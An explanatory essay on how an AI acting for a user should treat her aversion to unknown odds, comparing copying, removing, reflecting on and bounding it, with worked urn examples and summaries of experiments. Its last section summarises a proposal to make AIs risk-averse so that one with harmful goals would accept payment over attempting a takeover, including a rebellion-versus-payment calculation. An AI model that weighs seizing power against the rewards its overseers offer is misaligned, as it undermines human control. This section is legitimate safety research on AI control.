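An AI that chooses for someone who dislikes unknown odds could copy her aversion, remove it, keep only what she endorses on reflection, or hold every user's aversion within limits. These options can lead to different choices even in a simple case. Suppose the AI acts for the maxmin bettor, who has linear utility and priors for red from 0.35 to 0.65. It must choose between a sure $40 and a bet that pays $100 if the ball drawn from the unknown urn is red.

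| Answer | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Copy the aversion | Takes the $40, because she values the bet at $35 |
| Remove it | Takes the bet if its best estimate of the chance of red is above 40% |
| Keep what she endorses | Explains the choice to her and does what she then prefers |
| Set limits | Takes the bet if, for example, the limit is a 10% discount for unknown odds, which makes an even bet worth $45 |

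Most research on this question concerns risk, so applying it to ambiguity takes some inference. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, mention ambiguity aversion as one reason for disliking variable outcomes, but focus on people who want to avoid the worst outcomes even when they know the odds. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, considers only AIs that can assign a precise probability to every outcome.

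### A representative or a tool?

Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two roles for an AI. A proxy agent represents its user, as an executor or a press officer does, and should share her attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good results, and its developers decide how much risk it takes, perhaps by offering a few versions. If the contrast extends to ambiguity, a proxy would take the $40 for the bettor, while a tool would probably take the bet.

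Copying a person's ambiguity aversion makes most sense if it is part of what they value. In one of their examples, a cautious client learns that her financial adviser gambled her retirement savings and won, leaving her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If she cares only about money, she has lost nothing. If she also minds when other people take risks with her savings, she objects to the gamble even though it paid off. Someone who minds unknown odds could object in the same way to an AI that bet her savings on them.

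An AI has reasons to copy a person's ambiguity aversion even if the aversion is only a means to an end. Overriding it without her consent is paternalistic. The aversion may also be subjectively rational in Gilboa and colleagues' sense, which means that nobody could convince her it is wrong. And she may have to answer for what the AI does. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a user can accept an AI's actions as partly her own if it takes about as much risk as she would, but may disown them if it takes far more or far less.

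The argument for removing the aversion treats it as a strategy that an AI may be able to improve on. People hire advisers partly because they expect them to have better methods. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce an investment firm's illustration in which $10,000 grows between 1970 and 2014 to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio and $892,028 in an aggressive one. The largest loss was 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44% for the aggressive one. A client who insisted on caution in every investment could have ended up with less than half as much to retire on. A person who avoids every fund, supplier or treatment without a long record could lose out in a similar way.

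Some of a person's ambiguity aversion may also come from mistakes, such as trouble combining the odds in a two-stage bet or suspicion of a bet that nobody could have rigged. An AI that serves their interests has no reason to imitate those mistakes.

An AI can drop a person's ambiguity aversion and still account for her peace of mind. If she would give up money to avoid worrying, the utility function that the AI maximises for her should include the worry. But delegation can change how much she worries. If she sees only a yearly total, she may not worry about the individual bets.

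An AI that maximizes expected utility relies on a single probability estimate, which may be wrong. If it estimates an even chance of red but the urn holds only 35 red balls out of 100, it gives up a sure $40 for a bet that pays $35 on average, and the person it acts for bears the loss. Ambiguity-averse people object that expected utility treats a guess of ½ the same as a well-tested frequency of ½.

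### Asking the person to reflect

If the AI keeps only the ambiguity aversion she endorses on reflection, she can decide how much of her caution is a mistake. The AI would explain the consequences of her preference, as in the test of rationality that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed, and then follow whatever preference she still held. In the experiments on revision, explanations changed some people's choices but not others', so this approach would differ from both always copying the aversion and always removing it.

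Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an AI could also check back with the user after a bad result. It might tell her that the outcome had a 20% chance and ask whether she still wants it to make decisions like that. When the odds are unknown, the AI can't report a single probability, but it could give her a range and describe the evidence behind it.

The form of the question matters too. A review of ways to measure attitudes to risk concludes that choices between hypothetical lotteries are a poor guide, because the results shift with the stakes, the probabilities and the context. Asking people how willing they generally are to take risks gives more reliable but less detailed answers. If the same is true of ambiguity, an AI might learn more by asking the bettor how she feels about untested treatments than by offering her a long series of bets on imaginary urns.

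Even after reflection, a person may not settle on a single answer. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that many people would decline a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would be more willing to accept 100 such tosses. The series loses money only about 7% of the time. Someone could endorse both preferences after careful thought, so the instructions she gave the AI would depend on whether it had asked her about one choice or a hundred. The AI also selects which consequences to explain, and could lead her towards the answer its developers prefer.

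### Limits for everyone

Some attitudes seem unreasonable whoever holds them. Clatterbuck and colleagues think it would be unacceptable, for example, to let a self-driving car copy someone who drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. One design they describe is "deference with guardrails", in which the AI follows the user's attitude within a range that its developers consider reasonable. The investment firm's menu set similar limits, since none of its portfolios held only shares or only bonds.

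The least controversial limit on reproducing a person's ambiguity aversion would stop the AI from choosing an option that is worse than another in every state, such as a known bet with a smaller chance of winning than a binding coin bet. This limit would correct only behaviour that no standard model of ambiguity aversion justifies.

Another limit could address extreme pessimism. Someone who judged the unknown urn by its worst possible mix would trade a chance at $100 for a sure cent, and a developer might reasonably refuse to build an AI that made that trade for her. Limits could also apply when an AI acts for people who like unknown odds, especially if its gambles would endanger others.

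Developers also need a default for users whose attitude they do not know. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues for assuming the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, a carpool driver needs her passengers' permission to set off with broken seat belts, but not to arrive late because she stopped to fix the belts.

Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this counts the harm of losses but not of missed gains. An overcautious adviser's client loses a chance at something she values, so preferring a cautious default already assumes a strong aversion to risk. A default that assumed strong ambiguity aversion would be open to the same objection. If it led an AI to take the sure $40 for a user who is neutral towards ambiguity, and the urn was half red, the AI would have cost her $10 on average.

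### Whose ambiguity counts?

If an AI knows odds that the person does not, it matters whether it copies her choices or applies her attitude to its own evidence. Suppose a taste parameter of 0.3 describes the bettor's attitude in Gajdos and colleagues' rule, which shrinks the range of possible probabilities towards its centre. She knows nothing about the urn, so she takes the $40. The table shows what an AI would take for her if it knew more.

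| What the AI knows | Copy her choice | Apply her attitude to its evidence | Remove her aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more than she does | $40 | $40 (bet worth $35) | The bet (worth $50) |
| 35 to 65 balls are red | $40 | The bet (worth $45.50) | The bet (worth $50) |
| 50 balls are red | $40 | The bet (worth $50) | The bet (worth $50) |
| 38 balls are red | $40 | $40 (bet worth $38) | $40 (bet worth $38) |

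Once the AI knows the mix, it makes the same choice whether or not it applies her ambiguity aversion. Copying her original choice can give a different result, because that choice also reflected her ignorance of the mix. Even a faithful representative has little reason to copy it. She turned the bet down because she didn't know the odds, so a representative who knows them can choose differently and still respect her reason.

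The AI may also know less than the person it acts for. A shop owner might order confidently from a supplier she has dealt with for years, even though it has no published record. An AI that learned from her orders could conclude that she doesn't mind unproven suppliers, and then order from one that neither of them knows. Copying her choices would then make the AI too bold, rather than too cautious as in the urn example.

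The AI could remove some of the difficulty by telling her what it knows, but she must then decide how far to trust it. If it says that red has an even chance and she can't tell how good its estimates are, the bet may still be ambiguous to her. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend that developers publish track records, as American rules require retirement plans to publish their returns over one, five and ten years. They have risk in mind, but a track record could also reduce ambiguity. If events the AI gave a 50% chance have happened about half the time, its estimate for red is closer to known odds.

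### A hundred bets on red

An AI that handles someone's affairs will often make the same kind of choice many times. Suppose it faces 100 choices between a sure $40 and a bet that pays $100 if the ball drawn is red, each with a different unknown urn. If it takes the sure $40 every time, as the bettor would, she receives $4,000. The alternatives in the table are to bet on red every time, or to toss a fair coin before each draw and bet on red for heads and black for tails.

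| Policy | Average total if every urn is 50% red | If every urn is 35% red | If every urn is 65% red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure $40 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Bet on red | $5,000 | $3,500 | $6,500 |
| Toss a coin for each colour | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

With even odds and independent draws, betting on red has a standard deviation of $500 and pays less than $4,000 in total under 2% of the time. The bettor's caution then costs her $1,000 on average and protects her from little. But if every urn is 35% red, betting on red beats $4,000 only about one time in eight. Repetition averages out the luck of individual draws, but not uncertainty about the proportion of red when it is the same in every urn. An AI that can bet only on red therefore can't conclude from the number of bets alone that her caution is foolish.

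The coin removes that doubt, for the reason Raiffa gave. Each toss has an even chance of matching the ball, so the standard deviation is $500 and the chance of less than $4,000 is under 2%, whatever the urns contain. This holds even if the draws are not independent, as long as the AI tosses a coin separately for each one. If it tossed only once for all 100 bets, she could still have the wrong colour every time.

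In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, the bettor prefers each coin bet to the $40, so tossing coins does not override her attitude. An AI that can choose the colours, but copies her choices about bets on red, therefore gives up $1,000 on average that it should take according to her own preferences. The AI can also solve the commitment problem that Kuzmics and colleagues raised by placing each bet as soon as the coin lands, before she can change her mind.

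In few real decisions can a coin toss remove the ambiguity this way. It works for the urn because red and black are opposite bets on the same unknown quantity, with equal prizes. Suppose an established drug helps 40% of patients, while a new one helps somewhere between 35% and 65%. No treatment helps exactly the patients whom the new drug does not help. Tossing a coin between the two drugs would help between 37.5% and 52.5% of patients on average, which is a narrower range but still uncertain. A person who faces a major operation once in her life cannot rely on averages either.

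Even without a coin, repeated choices can help because the AI can learn from them. If the urns all have the same mix, it could bet on red 20 times as a trial. With 35% red, it would expect 7 wins and make $100 less on average than by taking the sure money. With 65% red, it would expect 13 wins and make $500 more, and it could then keep betting on red. If it copied the bettor's choice every time, it would never learn the mix. The trial is less useful if the urns differ, and it may be unacceptable if a single failure would be a disaster.

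### When one design chooses for many people

Designers face repeated choices on a larger scale, because one design determines the decisions made for all its users. Thoma's "moral proxy problem" is the question of whom an AI acts for. It could act for the individual who would otherwise have made the choice, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or for people who control many AIs at once, such as designers and regulators.

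In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Thoma expects many people to choose the certain rescue even after thinking about it, and she considers this neither irrational nor immoral.

For a designer who sets the policy for 100 independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that an AI acting for individuals may need to be risk-averse, while one acting for designers should be risk-neutral in each case. She adds that the argument for neutrality may also apply to an individual who faces the same kind of risk very often.

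Her conclusion depends on knowing the odds, so it does not carry over easily to ambiguity. Suppose the chance of saving the three people is the same in every case but could be anything from 30% to 70%. Gambling 100 times would then save between 90 and 210 people on average, so the designer can no longer be almost certain that gambling is better.

By pooling results, the AI's designer may be able to learn the true chance faster than any single rescue centre. Until she does, every copy of the AI repeats the same wrong estimate, whereas people who made their own estimates would err in different directions, and some of their errors would cancel out. Designers may therefore have more reason than individuals to be cautious about unknown odds, even though they have less reason to be cautious about known ones.

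Thoma finds serious problems whether AIs act for individuals or for their designers. If they act for individuals, many cautious choices can add up to a result that is almost certainly worse overall. If they act for their designers, users have to live with choices they would have rejected, and companies or governments gain control over matters that people used to decide for themselves. She does not think an AI can avoid these problems by acting for both, because someone must first settle whether the decision concerns one case or many.

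For AIs that act for individuals, she finds one argument promising. Reasonable people disagree about risk and should be free to follow their own attitudes. They also disagree about ambiguity. The argument seems strongest when an AI handles only one user's money, since the user's caution then affects nobody else. It is weaker for cars and rescue centres, where other people's lives depend on how averse to ambiguity the AI is.

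### How people choose for one another

People seem to treat ambiguity roughly the same way when choosing for others as when choosing for themselves. In *Ambiguity attitudes in decisions for others* (2016), König-Kersting and Trautmann found that people acting as agents showed the usual pattern for gains, avoiding ambiguity when the chance of winning was moderate and seeking it when the chance was low, whether or not they were accountable for their choices. In an experiment with 287 participants, described in Virginia Tech's *PPE Research Group Explores Other-Regarding Preferences Under Ambiguity* (2020), people tended to be ambiguity-averse both for themselves and for one other person.

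In *Ambiguity Attitudes in the Loss Domain*, Xu, Xu and Tucker (2018) had 236 participants in New Zealand each earn 20 New Zealand dollars by adding up numbers, then risk losing 15 of those dollars. Some chose for themselves between a bag with a known mix of coloured balloons and one with an unknown mix, and others chose for another participant. The table gives the known chance of losing that participants found as bad as the unknown one. Because these are losses, a figure above the neutral one indicates ambiguity aversion.

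| Neutral figure | Average, choosing for oneself | Average, choosing for someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.499 | 0.495 |
| 0.10 | 0.112 | 0.132 |

On average, people were close to neutral about ambiguity when the loss was more likely and averse to it when the loss was unlikely. They may have been slightly more averse for others than for themselves when the loss was unlikely, but the evidence is weak, and Xu and colleagues conclude that there is no systematic difference between the two. They had expected a difference because people often treat known risks differently when choosing for others, and in several studies people were less averse to losses when doing so.

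Being cautious for someone else is not always kind. Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig (2019), in *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, had people learn the odds by sampling outcomes. On average, participants took fewer risks with another person's winnings than with their own, but only when the riskier option had the higher expected payoff, so their extra caution reduced the other person's expected winnings.

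These experiments measured what agents chose, which may differ from what the people they chose for would have wanted. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether people want an agent to share their ambiguity aversion. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that users will trust an AI more if it matches their attitude to risk, but they did not measure this. The professions they discuss follow different rules. A personal assistant works as the client wishes, but a doctor does not have to order every test that a very cautious patient wants.

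Some people may want an AI acting for them to be less ambiguity-averse than they are. In an experiment with DVDs as prizes, ambiguity aversion disappeared when nobody could judge the participants' choices, and returned when they had to announce beforehand which DVD they preferred. If the bettor avoids unknown odds partly because she fears looking foolish, an AI that chooses for her in private could leave out that part of her aversion. But she may want the AI to keep it if she will have to explain its choices to her family or employer.

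An AI without instructions could also apply its own attitude to ambiguity, as human agents do. Most of the language models that Tak and colleagues tested chose known odds far more consistently than people usually do. Telling a model about its user may help only up to a point. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that models made reasonable choices for a described person in simple cases involving risk, but did worse in more complex economic decisions. Further training on preferred answers improved how they handled losses. These results do not show whether models can match a person's attitude to ambiguity, as opposed to risk.

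### Making AIs cautious about their own resources

A separate proposal, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), recommends training AIs to be risk-averse to protect people from any that have harmful goals and might otherwise try to seize power. Each extra dollar or unit of computing power would matter less to a risk-averse AI the more it already had. It would prefer a likely modest payment to a less likely takeover, so people could pay it to cooperate.

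In one example, the AI's utility from wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This never rises above 1, however rich the AI becomes. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. An offer of about $394, which Forethought calculates is about 10 cents a day, is then enough to make it cooperate. The plan fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid.

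This AI would also take a sure $40 for itself over an even chance of $100, but for a different reason than the bettor's. It dislikes the gamble even though it knows the odds. The bettor would take that gamble, but she turns down the $100 bet on the unknown urn because she doesn't know its odds. The proposal also concerns what the AI wants for itself. An AI trained this way could still take the bet on the unknown urn for a client who wanted it to, because the client's winnings would not change the AI's wealth.
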